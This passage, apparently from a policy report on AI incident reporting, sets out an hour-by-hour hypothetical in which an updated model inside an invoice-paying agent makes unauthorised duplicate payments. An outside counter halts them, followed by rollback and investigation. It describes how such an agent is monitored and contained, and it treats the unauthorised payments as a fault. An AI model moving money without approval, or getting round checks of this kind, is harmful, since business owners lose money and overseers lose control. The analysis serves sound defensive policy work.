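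To address the objection about cost, legislators could require an annual public list of the reports that led to a changed product, warning or rule. They could also give the reporting duty an expiry date, one of the options Gailmard and colleagues suggest, so that its supporters would have to show results to keep it.

### A faulty payment agent, hour by hour

Suppose a software company sells an agent, built on a large developer's model, that pays invoices for 400,000 small businesses in the eastern United States and Canada. The agent pays each invoice after the business owner approves it. During office hours, it makes 240,000 payments an hour, averaging $800 each.

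A week ago the developer updated the model in stages and saw nothing wrong. The fault appears only when suppliers send payment reminders, most of which go out on the first of the month. The new version treats some reminders as new invoices that the owner has already approved. At 9:00 on the first, 1 payment in 200 is a duplicate that nobody authorised, which amounts to 20 a minute.

The company has a simple program outside the model that counts repeat payments, meaning payments of the same amount to the same recipient within 30 days. There are normally about 12 an hour. The company has set a limit of 40 an hour, which the count would almost never reach by chance.

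| Time | What happens | Automatic or human | Where today's arrangements would stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | The count reaches 40. The program holds all further repeat payments and alerts an engineer | Automatic | No AI reporting law requires such a limit |
| 9:20 | The engineer reads ten held payments, confirms the fault and keeps the hold | Human | Without the limit, the company waits for customers to complain |
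| 10:00 | The company sends a first notice to the AI contact point, which alerts the developer, banks and Canadian authorities | Human | No such contact point exists, and California's law does not cover a loss of this kind |
| 11:00 | The developer asks other companies using this version to count their repeat payments. Two find the same pattern | Human request, automatic count | The developer may not know who uses its model for payments |
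| 13:00 | The developer restores the previous version | Human | Nobody outside the company can require a narrow restriction quickly |
| 17:00 | The company has told every affected owner, and banks are trying to recover the money | Human | Recipients may have spent it, or their banks may be abroad |
| Next day | An investigator secures the logs and both versions of the model | Human | Nobody has a clear right to demand them, and some logs may be gone |

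The hold limits the loss to about 40 payments, or $32,000. If the company had set no limit and had noticed the problem only at 16:00, the agent would have made 8,400 unauthorised payments worth $6.7 million, a difference that no reporting deadline could make up.

Stopping every payment would be safer for the company but could leave thousands of people without their wages, so managers decided months earlier that the program would hold only repeat payments. The hold gives the engineer time to decide whether it is too wide or too narrow.

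The decision to roll back is harder because the previous version has a security flaw that the update fixed, and attackers may know about it. The developer could leave the new version running while companies hold repeat payments, but it cannot be sure that all of them have a program to do so. It chooses the rollback and warns customers about the old flaw. If one of the companies ran its own copy of an open model, the developer could only send that company a warning, which might go unread.

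Under today's rules, each organisation could reasonably conclude that the problem was someone else's responsibility. The banks would have carried out valid instructions. The software company's security team would find no intruder. The developer would see a model working normally for nearly everyone. Each business owner would see one odd payment, which she might take for her own mistake.

The investigator runs 3,000 of that morning's saved tasks through both versions. The new one makes 15 unauthorised payments and the old one makes none, although the old version's true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The developer's tests contained no reminders, so the developer adds some. But the investigator finds a more general weakness in the software company's design, which lets the model itself mark an invoice as approved. She recommends keeping approvals in a record that the model can read but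 not change. The regulator sends her finding to every company on the register whose agent can move money.
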